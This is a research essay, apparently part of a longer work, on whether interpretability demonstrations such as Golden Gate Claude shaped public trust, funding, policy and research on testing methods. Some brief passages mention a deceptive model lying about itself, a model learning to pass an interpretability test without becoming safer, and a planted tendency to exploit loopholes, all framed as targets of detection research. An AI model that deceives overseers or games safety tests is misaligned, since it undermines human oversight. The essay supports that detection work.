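*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explaining an AI system's answers helps people trust the right ones and doubt the wrong ones. The experiments used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the people it was helping. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not make teams of a person and an AI more accurate. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites work by Kaur and colleagues, who found that even data scientists often misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much.

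An explanation may not even need to fit the case. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) traces this idea to Langer and colleagues, who found that people notice when an explanation is missing but may be satisfied with one that contains no information. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large the error was in a model's prediction. All of them saw the model's inputs and how much each had contributed. Some also read a plain-language explanation, either of that prediction or, as a placebo, of a different one.

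Average confidence was 3.81 without a written explanation, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with a placebo, which was a mismatched explanation. Accuracy was 45%, 48% and 46%, respectively. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and the placebo's effect on confidence narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The experiment did not show that the correct explanation helped more than the placebo, and both had only a small effect on confidence.

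Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates hard exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The five groups had 25 people each. Some saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it had generated before its answer. The table gives the share of correct and wrong answers that each group accepted. Its last column follows from the paper's accuracy figures.

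| What accompanied the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Reasoning traces and one-sided arguments both raised acceptance of correct answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones, which fits poorly with the description of them in the paper's abstract as persuasive but not informative. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest, at 47%, in the group given no explanation. They suggest that people in this group knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones without help. Each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.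 The most promising result is that people shown arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers.

Two other studies show why ratings of trust are hard to interpret. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its displayed reasoning contained errors. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), about 130 people saw visual explanations of an AI system's decisions with and without text written by a language model. The text raised their trust by 0.26 points and their sense of understanding by 0.35, which may differ from how well they actually understood.

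*The Drawback of Insight* (2024) reports that people who were less comfortable with new technology agreed with an AI classifier less often when it gave an explanation than when it gave none, whether the explanation was meaningful or a placebo.

### Paid participants and viral demonstrations

None of these experiments used Golden Gate Claude, an attribution graph or a J-lens readout. When *AI and Consciousness* (2026) discusses why people see chatbots as conscious, it concentrates on the chatbots' behaviour, because ordinary users normally have no information about what happens inside them. The J-lens publicity made such information available to millions of people, and we don't know how it affected them.

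The participants were mostly students or paid online workers who read what the researchers gave them. People who see a viral demonstration have usually chosen to click on it, often because someone they trust shared it, and may see it again for weeks. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure could have effects that don't appear in a single session, and that a small effect could matter across a very large audience. The effect could also be weaker outside experiments, since someone scrolling past a headline pays less attention than a participant who has to pass a reading test.

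The experiments also measured satisfaction, agreement and trust. They did not test whether people had mistaken one kind of claim for another. Researchers could test whether the bridge chatbot misled people by showing it to one group, giving another group a plain description of the same result, and asking both how many of Claude's other features would work just as well. A large difference between the two groups' estimates would show that the demonstration had affected beliefs about reliability.

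Even that would be weak evidence about funders and researchers, who have more expertise, more time and colleagues to consult. None of these studies measured grants or career changes, and a 0.4-point rise in satisfaction can't be used to estimate the effect on either.

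## What funding and policy documents say

Calls for grant proposals, investments and statements to lawmakers come with dates, usually reasons and often sums, so they are better evidence about money and policy than ratings from paid volunteers. But funders write calls to attract good applications, not to explain how they became interested in the subject. Rosental's account of the investors' conference suggests that a demonstration can start a conversation that ends in a grant, and the paperwork could easily leave that out. A mention of a demonstration shows that the funder at least noticed it, but a funder may also have seen demonstrations that it doesn't mention.

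### Forty million dollars for safety research

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical research on AI safety. According to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Its stated reason was misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people. It wanted to prepare for the chance that AI could do most knowledge workers' tasks within a few years.

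Open Philanthropy's funding covered 21 research areas, seven of them under the heading "model transparency", which includes most of interpretability. It starred its eight favourite areas, including only one of these seven: using a model's internals for practical tasks, such as steering it or finding inputs that make it misbehave. It explained that real-world applications of interpretability had been limited, and that researchers had found few cases where it did better than methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

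A longer guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), called sparse autoencoders "a significant breakthrough" for finding what a model represents, then listed their defects. Their reconstruction errors seemed to persist, it was unclear how often a feature stood for just one thing, and the autoencoders could miss the most basic units a model used. Anyone proposing a new way to find features had to name the weakness their project would address. The foundation preferred large departures from sparse autoencoders to small improvements.

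Open Philanthropy cited the paper behind Golden Gate Claude in lists of technical work on sparse autoencoders. It gave more space to Anthropic's later study of side effects, noting that steering with features had reduced bias no better than prompting did. It required applicants who wanted to use a model's internals for a practical task to compare their method with the strongest baselines available. Golden Gate Claude may have helped to interest Open Philanthropy in steering, but the original demonstration had not included such comparisons.

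Open Philanthropy did credit one technical result with influencing other researchers. In a paper for specialists, Neel Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered a small network. The foundation called this "a concrete example of what interpretability success looks like" and said it had led to a lot of further work. It also thought it reasonable to worry that researchers would fit their methods too closely to this one network, and offered to pay for a wider range of examples.

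In the guide, Open Philanthropy also asked for controls on probes, because a powerful probe can detect a property that the model doesn't represent. It suggested, for example, training the same probe on activations from a randomized network. Suppose a probe tells true statements from false ones 90% of the time in the trained model and 85% of the time in the randomized one, when guessing would score 50%. The probe and the texts then account for 35 of the 40 percentage points above chance, and what the model learned accounts for only 5. Adebayo and colleagues had used the same idea to test saliency maps. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for tests of interpretability methods as well as for new methods, and it listed benchmarks as a separate research area.

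### Other funders and the White House

Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. The pilot programme was open to individuals and institutions worldwide and aimed to develop new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. Applications closed on 26 May 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic released the J-lens, so that release cannot have prompted the programme. People who worry about AI safety were already concerned about deception before Anthropic mentioned it in announcing the bridge chatbot, so a funder could have chosen the topic without the chatbot's influence.

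The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The plan argued that models are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake because nobody can reliably explain why a model produced a particular output. The recommendation included no funding figure and cited no interpretability result. Nothing connects the plan to the attribution graphs except that it was published four months after them.

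The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also urged policymakers to encourage interpretability research. It divided the field into mechanistic work, which it considered precise but impractical, and work on a model's broader representations, which it considered practical but imprecise. It concluded that neither gives a complete understanding of a model. Like the White House, ARI based its case on what researchers can't yet explain. An impressive demonstration could weaken that case if it led lawmakers to think the problem was nearly solved.

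### Amodei's appeal for money and time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, connected the demonstrations to requests for money and policy more directly than anyone else. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) argued that people need to understand AI systems before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful. A deceptive model would lie if asked whether it was deceptive, so somebody has to look inside it. Amodei wanted a test, comparable to an MRI scan, that would be very likely to find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He also wanted developers to avoid training models directly on the test's results, because a model might then learn to pass the test without becoming safer.

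Amodei wrote that several recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. He singled out Golden Gate Claude as the most memorable use of features and compared steering to "zapping a precise part of someone's brain". He did not mention the side effects that Anthropic had reported six months earlier. He also wrote that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that figure includes dead features, and the number of working ones was closer to 12 million. Either number would be a tiny fraction of the billion or more concepts that Amodei said even a small model might contain.

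However, he emphasised other work when he explained why he had become so confident. One example was the attribution graphs that Anthropic had published the month before. These traced, for instance, how Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas: a "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activated "Austin". The other was an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

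Amodei's account is therefore good evidence that interpretability results raised his expectations. It is weaker evidence for the effect of public demonstrations, because he ran the company that did the research and didn't need a demonstration to learn about it. Readers outside the company probably found the bridge chatbot and the rhyming poem the easiest parts of the essay to remember.

He said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. To show how quickly the field was moving, he pointed out that a year earlier nobody could trace a network's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it.

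That progress consisted mostly of discoveries, whereas a medical scan has to work reliably on patients who weren't selected in advance. Attribution graphs had given satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. Amodei didn't discuss AxBench or Google DeepMind's disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders, both of which appeared in the first three months of 2025. He did acknowledge a gap between "abstract theory" and "practical value". I think his forecast could still be right, but the results he described are little help in judging whether the goal is five years away or twenty.

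Amodei asked other companies to put more resources into interpretability, naming Google DeepMind and OpenAI. As a commercial incentive, he warned that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a unique advantage, especially in industries that need explanations for decisions. He also encouraged academics, particularly neuroscientists, to join the field and mentioned that Anthropic's team was hiring.

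He asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not want governments to require scans of AI models, because the methods were too immature for a law to specify what companies should do. He also asked for export controls on chips to China. He reasoned that if democracies had a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to make interpretability work before building the most powerful systems, but that if China caught up, competition would make any delay practically impossible.

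Amodei already supported both policies, so interpretability gave him another argument for them but doesn't seem to have led him to them. He said he had long supported export controls, and Anthropic had already suggested disclosure rules to a California task force. He called all his proposals "good ideas in their own right". California later passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to disclose safety information. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei said that Anthropic had played a key role in the law.

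### Investors in Goodfire

Goodfire, where Cammarata works, raised $7 million in August 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026, when investors valued it at $1.25 billion. Anthropic took part in the April 2025 round, and Amodei wrote that month that his company was investing in interpretability start-ups.

The first round came three months after Golden Gate Claude and the second about three weeks after the attribution graphs. Investors usually negotiate for some time before a company announces a round, so the second was probably well under way when the graphs appeared. The largest round, three times the size of the one before it, came after AxBench and after Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. This timing suggests that investors were not simply following the public record of successes and failures.

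Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, gave Sequoia Capital a different reason for starting the company. He said people were using neural networks in more and more critical settings and would need to understand, edit and debug them. He wanted people to be able to design networks rather than just grow them. Golden Gate Claude was a vivid example of editing a network, so an investor who had tried it would have understood that part of the pitch quickly. A demonstration could plausibly help a company raise money this way, but Ho's reason was the spread of AI, which was happening without such demonstrations.

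### A claim that the problem was solved

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, used interpretability to argue for less regulation. One of its partners, Martin Casado, told a US Senate forum that advocates of safety guidelines often point to the "black box" nature of AI models, and claimed that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). The firm made nearly the same claim in a letter to President Biden and in a statement to the UK Parliament.

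The claim filled a gap in Casado's defence of open-source AI. He argued that open software is safe because thousands or even millions of people check every line for faults. That may be true of ordinary code, but a neural network's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and nobody can read through them to find dangerous tendencies, which were the critics' main worry. The comparison with ordinary software holds only if researchers have solved the black-box problem, so that outsiders can inspect an open model much as they inspect a program.

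Casado did not name the advances. The dates rule out some possibilities:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5 September 2023 | Deadline for evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into language models |
| October 2023 | Anthropic publishes sparse autoencoder results for a one-layer language model |
| November 2023 | Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Biden |
| 6 December 2023 | Casado's statement to the Senate forum |
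| 2 February 2024 | The Lords committee's report |
| May 2024 | Golden Gate Claude |

Golden Gate Claude, the attribution graphs and the J-lens came too late to have inspired the claim. Anthropic's October paper fits the dates of the two American statements and had attracted attention outside the field, but it dealt with a tiny model, not a commercial chatbot.

The date of the British statement is less certain. The House of Lords' official page for the inquiry, *Large language models*, gives the submission deadline. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares place the statement after the letter to Biden, which would mean the firm submitted it late. If the firm met the deadline, it made the claim before Anthropic's paper existed.

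The firm also seems to have adapted one text for several audiences. In a reposted copy of Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, a passage about competition with China closely matches one in Casado's Senate statement, with Britain replacing the United States in most places. One sentence still calls "America's AI leadership" crucial. If the firm reused its lobbying material this way, it could easily have repeated the black-box claim without checking it against new research each time.

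Researchers rejected the claim. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it was not "within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Yudkowsky and Soares, who campaign against developing superhuman AI, also cite Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had worked on sparse autoencoders. Gao said in 2024 that people don't understand how neural networks work.

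The statement's signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack. Carmack later said that he hadn't proofread it and that the claim was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much about the issue. Casado also admitted, when pressed, that the claim wasn't true. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares knew, neither the firm nor any signatory had contacted either government to correct it. *Lies and deception* (2024), by Lovely and a co-author, reported that Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page months after his admission. They wrote during a fight over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the firm opposed. They plainly sided with the bill's supporters, but that doesn't affect Casado's admission.

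The House of Lords (2024) committee does not appear to have believed the claim, since its report still treated the opacity of language models as a problem. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the committee explained that people typically call the process a "black box" because they can't always trace how a model uses an input to produce an output. The committee counted this among its concerns about using such models in critical national infrastructure.

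This episode shows that people can use greatly exaggerated accounts of progress in interpretability to oppose regulation. It doesn't show that the tactic worked or that a demonstration misled the firm. Casado named no demonstration, and the best-known ones came later. Casper later cited the claim in his criticism of Anthropic, but a laboratory's honest warnings do little to stop people who haven't read the research from misusing it.

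### Other reasons for the growth in funding

Funding for interpretability would probably have grown along with the rest of AI even without public demonstrations. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that in early 2025 the field received about 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable. Suppose spending on capabilities is $100 billion a year and interpretability gets $10 million. If spending on capabilities triples and the ratio stays the same, interpretability gets $30 million, even if nobody has become more convinced of its value. To detect an effect of demonstrations, one would have to look for a rise in the ratio, which a rough guess for a single year can't show.

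The philanthropic funders said they were motivated by concern about safety. That concern also explains why Open Philanthropy spread its money over so many areas, most of which did not involve looking inside models. If it had been drawn mainly by interpretability's pictures, it would have had little reason to give seven of its eight stars to other areas.

Some people wanted interpretability funded long before it had produced many results. Yudkowsky and Soares recall telling a major foundation, about a decade earlier, to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way. They thought that grant-makers could tell good research from bad more easily in interpretability than in their own field, and that established researchers could move into it quickly. The foundation did not spend the billion dollars. If they were right, interpretability may attract money partly because it looks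 like ordinary science to grant-makers.

A later demonstration did impress Yudkowsky. In 2024 the research laboratory Transluce showed him a language model that wrongly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers had used another AI to describe what activated each neuron. Some of the descriptions for the neurons most active on the question mentioned the 9/11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

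Yudkowsky started applauding. He had never before seen anyone find a mistaken influence inside a language model and remove it. But he and Soares still described the result as one foot of progress up a thousand-foot mountain, and they would have recommended the billion dollars without it. The demonstration impressed at least this one influential supporter, but it did little to change what he thought funders should do.

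Personal networks also matter. Open Philanthropy wrote that its list of research areas was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew well, and that it had consulted technical advisers when drawing up the list. Amodei calls Olah his friend, and the two worked at Google and OpenAI before they helped to found Anthropic. He writes that the founders decided at the start to make interpretability a central part of the company. That was years before Golden Gate Claude, although Olah's group had already published its images of neurons and circuits. Because Amodei knew both Olah and his research, the separate effect of the images on him can't be measured.

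Commercial motives have become easier to see over time. In his 2025 essay, Amodei noted that the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, which can prevent them from using AI whose decisions nobody can explain. A company that could explain those decisions would have a product to sell to lenders. In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic's stock market flotation, he answered a critic by listing safety measures that had been costly for the company. Mowshowitz's summary of the list includes strict biological safeguards, a delayed model and support for export controls, but not interpretability research. Amodei may have just left it out, but it would make sense for him not to count it as a sacrifice, since he had told competitors a year and a half earlier that it could give Anthropic an advantage over them.

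## Studies of the research literature and the work on testing methods

If demonstrations had drawn researchers away from testing, the number of papers presenting new methods would probably have grown faster than the number checking them. Nobody appears to have compared the two groups directly, but several studies have made similar counts.

### Counting papers

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five large AI conferences. "Mechanistic interpretability" appeared in 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The conferences also grew, but the topic's share of papers rose from about 0.1% to 0.5%. This doesn't show that demonstrations caused the growth. Papers on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up documents before answering, rose from 22 in 2024 to 97 in 2025 without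 a public demonstration like Golden Gate Claude.

Publication counts from databases are smaller. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) found only 23 publications from 2024 on mechanistic interpretability in the Web of Science, compared with 1,963 on "explainable artificial intelligence". They point out that such databases miss much of the field's work because researchers published it on blogs and forums. Anthropic, for example, published its best-known interpretability papers on its own website.

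The best list of work on sparse autoencoders comes from Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. Of the 138 studies they chose, one dates from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to mid-October. They warn against reading these counts as a growth curve, since they selected the studies for a survey and dated some by a later version. The counts do show that many researchers kept working on the method after the disappointing tests of early 2025. They don't show how many of the studies were tests, because "evaluation" is not one of the eight topics the survey counts by year.

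Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, come closest to comparing work on new methods with work on evaluation. They had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers on explaining AI models, from three machine-learning conferences. A new method was the main contribution of 77% of the papers, and 17% proposed a new way to measure the quality of explanations. Only 11% included a study with human users, but 56% reported some test of faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model does. Since 77% and 56% add up to 133%, at least 33% of the papers must have both presented a new method and tested faithfulness, so the people doing the testing had often invented the method.

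The figures for each conference give a rough idea of change over time:

| Conference | Mainly about mechanistic interpretability | Proposed a new evaluation metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 18% | 19% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 23% | 16% |
| ICML 2023 | 8% | 13% |
| ICML 2024 | 17% | 15% |
| ICLR 2024 | 20% | 16% |
| ICLR 2025 | 30% | 24% |

Mechanistic interpretability took a larger share at all three conferences, while the share of papers with new metrics fell at one and rose at two. Researchers submitted their ICLR 2025 papers in the autumn of 2024, a few months after Golden Gate Claude. If the chatbot had pulled people away from evaluation, the share of papers with new metrics should have begun to drop at that conference, but it rose. The published fractions imply a rise from 15 papers out of 92 to 39 out of 163, which could be chance.

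The language model recorded what authors claimed, without assessing the quality of their tests. The researchers checked only 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22. The study's figures also imply roughly 60 papers on mechanistic interpretability at these three conferences in 2024, more than twice as many as Khanbayov and Kurban's keyword search found at five conferences. Because two reasonable methods differ this much, small changes from one year to the next mean little.

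### Who uses the results

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied whether researchers outside interpretability build on its work. They collected every paper published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on language processing, along with the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in all. They also surveyed 138 people, most of whom worked outside interpretability.

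A random interpretability or analysis paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random paper on machine translation. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. In the survey, 60% of respondents who did not work on interpretability said it had given them research ideas. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects were not strongly influenced by any interpretability work, according to automatic labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar.

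Mosbach and colleagues left out machine-learning conferences, forum posts and Anthropic's blog posts, so their citation data miss most of the demonstrations. Their category of interpretability work is also broad enough to include datasets for measuring stereotypes. But because the data leave out most of the demonstrations, they show that interpretability research widely influenced other researchers through ordinary conference papers, without chatbots or interactive pictures.

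People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution to progress lower than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the field better, or that outsiders may read mainly its most influential papers while insiders also read the average ones. If the second explanation is right, a striking demonstration could raise outsiders' opinion of the field even if the typical paper did not change.

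There is some evidence that popularity affects which tools people use. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had chosen a particular explanation method. The most common reason was ease of use (53%), followed by popularity (47%). Only 29% mentioned rigorous research behind the method. However, most respondents used feature attribution, which includes saliency maps, so recent demonstrations of language models can't explain much of that popularity.

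In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) rate the field's influence lower. They interpret the citation study as showing that interpretability mostly changes how people think, and that few citations credit it with changing how anyone trains or builds a model. Mosbach and colleagues had instead stressed that, among papers on other subjects that drew heavily on the ten most-cited interpretability papers, more than a third proposed new methods. Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva co-wrote both papers, which differ in emphasis more than they disagree.

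Orgad and colleagues also report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were criticised by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable, meaning that the findings did not help anyone decide what to do. The figure is hard to interpret, partly because one critical reviewer was enough for a paper to count. If each paper had three reviewers, and each independently had an 8% chance of making this complaint, about 22% of papers (1 − 0.92³) would receive it at least once. The workshop also attracted people who were trying to be practical, so the rate elsewhere could be much higher.

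Orgad and colleagues attribute the preference for new methods over tests to incentives rather than publicity. Conferences accept papers for presenting new methods, and reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat the old ones on an established benchmark, but interpretability has had few benchmarks that everyone accepts. These incentives would have the same effect even if no demonstration had ever reached the public.

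### Claims about causes

A successful intervention can mislead, even though it is usually the best evidence in an interpretability paper. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is 1 for French text and −1 for German, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in normal use, although later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher believes that the direction (0.71, 0.71) represents the language. To test this, the researcher uses patching, copying the layer's value along that direction from one run of the model into another.

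For French text the activations are (1, 0), and their dot product with the direction is 0.71. For German text they are (−1, 0), and the dot product is −0.71. To copy the French amount into the German run, the researcher adds the difference, 1.42, times the direction:

(−1, 0) + 1.42 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, 1)

The patch has changed the second number from 0 to 1, so the later layers respond and the answer changes, but through a route that the model never uses by itself. The researcher could wrongly conclude that this is where the model stores the language that it uses to answer. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that patching can mislead in this way.

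The researcher wrongly assumed that patching works only through routes already in use. Economists call such a condition an identification assumption, because it must hold for a result to identify a cause, and they expect authors to state it. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether interpretability researchers state their identification assumptions.

Lin and Liu began with ten papers, including Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five, including both of Anthropic's, supported a causal claim with a score or a successful intervention without stating what else had to be true for the claim to hold. One person did all the coding, and they chose the papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

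In a larger audit, two people separately assessed 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year. They again found no dedicated section in any paper, but this is very weak evidence because an abstract doesn't show whether the full paper has one. They judged that between 19 and 26 of the papers offered a score in place of an assumption, depending on how one settles their disagreements. They agreed only 57% of the time on whether authors had disclosed any assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

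A paper can also give readers reason to doubt an assumption without having a section that discusses it. Work on sparse autoencoders often assumes that the features they find are the model's own units. Lin and Liu found no explicit statement of this assumption in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, but Templeton and colleagues reported in that paper that one "San Francisco" feature became eleven in a larger autoencoder, which should make a careful reader doubt it. Leask and colleagues later tested the assumption more directly and found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one.

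The audit's most encouraging result is that, under the stricter rule, only two of seven papers on patching used a score in place of an assumption, compared with all six on sparse autoencoders. Lin and Liu think that critical work such as Makelov and colleagues' had made people who use patching more careful. With so few papers, this is only weak evidence that testing can change how specialists work without attracting much public attention.

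### Giving a method the chance to fail

In 2020, the year of *Zoom In*, Leavitt and Morcos called for interpretability research to make falsifiable claims, meaning claims that some possible result would show to be wrong. They argued that researchers too often settled for building intuition, according to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A heatmap or a picture of a neuron can suggest how a model works without committing anyone to a prediction. The criticism is fair for a feature visualization shown alone, but it applies less well to the curve detectors in *Zoom In*, because the detector that the researchers wrote by hand could have behaved quite differently from the original. Six years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still cites new papers calling for falsifiable and reproducible claims.

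Researchers can give a method the chance to fail by applying it where there is nothing to find. Adebayo and colleagues did this with saliency maps by scrambling a network's weights. In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, whereas the experiment that Shi and colleagues describe made the autoencoder's own directions nearly random. Heap and colleagues then scored the features with a standard automatic procedure. Like Goodfire's test of neurons, it measures how well written descriptions predict when each feature is active.

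A much lower score on the random model would count in favour of the procedure, as with the randomized networks that Open Philanthropy suggested for checking probes. If features from a trained model scored 0.85 and those from a random one 0.83, a high score would be almost no evidence that the features reveal anything about the model's training.

The results were closer to the unfavourable case. In agarriga's summary, the procedure seemed to work just as well on random models as on trained ones, although not all of the paper's results were negative. Lamsiyah and colleagues said more cautiously that the average scores were similar in several of the settings tested.

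This result weakens average scores as evidence that autoencoders are reliable, but it leaves the evidence for the feature behind Golden Gate Claude mostly intact. Even a random network passes on information about its input. The word "bridge" always enters as the same list of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word in a network that has learned nothing about bridges, and the description "the word 'bridge'" will predict very well when that feature is active. The Golden Gate Claude feature also responded to sentences about the bridge in other languages and to photographs of it, and there is no reason to expect a random network to connect these.

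*Towards Monosemanticity* had already described a random-weight control in 2023, an autoencoder trained on a version of Anthropic's one-layer model with random weights. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to single words or pieces of words, and the researchers could not make much sense of the rest. Defenders of the method can fairly say that it passed this test, but the researchers judged this by looking at the features of a very small model. The automatic scores that researchers use when there are too many features to look at did not pick up the same difference between trained and random models.

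*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a broader argument. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent activity in its brain. A scan measures thousands of spots separately. If each of 10,000 spots has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about ten will appear active even in a dead fish. The neuroscientists were warning colleagues who didn't correct for these false alarms.

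Much the same can happen in a search through a model's features. The largest autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million working features. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of matching a given description by coincidence, a researcher looking for that description would expect about 12 coincidental matches. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) summarizes the paper's remedy as treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

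### Benchmarks

SAEBench, presented at ICML in 2025, scores sparse autoencoders on a range of tasks. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, it lets people compare hundreds of publicly available autoencoders. The developers found that autoencoders with better scores on the usual technical measures did not reliably do better on practical tasks.

Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example of why one measure isn't enough. In an experiment with artificial data, researchers knew the 128 true features and could check how many an autoencoder recovered. One common design recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Allowing more features normally makes reconstruction more accurate, so someone who measured only reconstruction would probably have chosen the worse setting. Nobody has a list of true features for a real language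 model, so a benchmark has to use several indirect tests.

MIB, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also appeared in 2025. It covers two problems, and Orgad and colleagues note that researchers previously had no common way to compare methods for solving them. The first is to find the circuit that carries out a task. The second is to find where a model stores an intermediate value, such as the digit to carry in a sum. A researcher can check the answer by replacing that value with one from a different sum and seeing whether the result changes as it should. On the second problem, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. More than a year later, Cammarata's essay made a related point to a much larger audience.

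AxBench, the steering comparison, belongs to the same group of benchmarks from 2025. Together they are good evidence that researchers were testing methods after Golden Gate Claude. The benchmarks came partly from people who build the methods. Neel Nanda, whose team released Google DeepMind's autoencoders, co-wrote SAEBench with Curt Tigges, who later led Goodfire's technical paper on neurons, Johnny Lin, who created the website Neuronpedia, and others. At least these three could work on both public tools and testing.

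Some testing barely appears in the literature. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes a platform for reproductions, negative results and partial results that don't fit into a paper. It mentions two studies that gave competing explanations of the same mechanism in a network. Resolving such conflicts requires going back to the experiments. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a system that checks interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the text. Its developers tried it on 30 pieces of research by people and AI agents. If most failed reproductions stay in private notes, counts of papers will understate how much testing people do.

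### Comparing audiences and citations

Tests have reached fewer people than demonstrations. Anyone with a web browser could use Golden Gate Claude, and a New York Times podcast featured it, while AxBench was a conference paper. When a test does reach the public, news coverage can misstate the results, as ifeng did when it overstated how much of the J-lens work Nanda had reproduced.

The balance between demonstrations and tests looks different among specialists. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite the paper behind Golden Gate Claude in their introduction, in a list of work that made autoencoders larger or more widely available. To judge the evidence, they rely on Heap and colleagues' random models and Kantamneni and colleagues' comparisons with simpler probes. Orgad and colleagues and Moshkovitz and colleagues both cite AxBench early on as evidence of the field's problems. These are critical papers,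 which naturally cite criticism, but they also show that the tests were not obscure in the field.

No good citation count exists for these pairs. Several demonstrations were blog posts or web pages, which citation databases cover badly, and the tests are one to several years newer, so they have had less time to be cited. Even a perfect count would favour the demonstrations. Suppose one demonstration leads to ten tests, and each test cites the demonstration and half of the tests before it. The demonstration ends up with 10 citations and the average test with 2.25, although ten of the eleven papers are tests.

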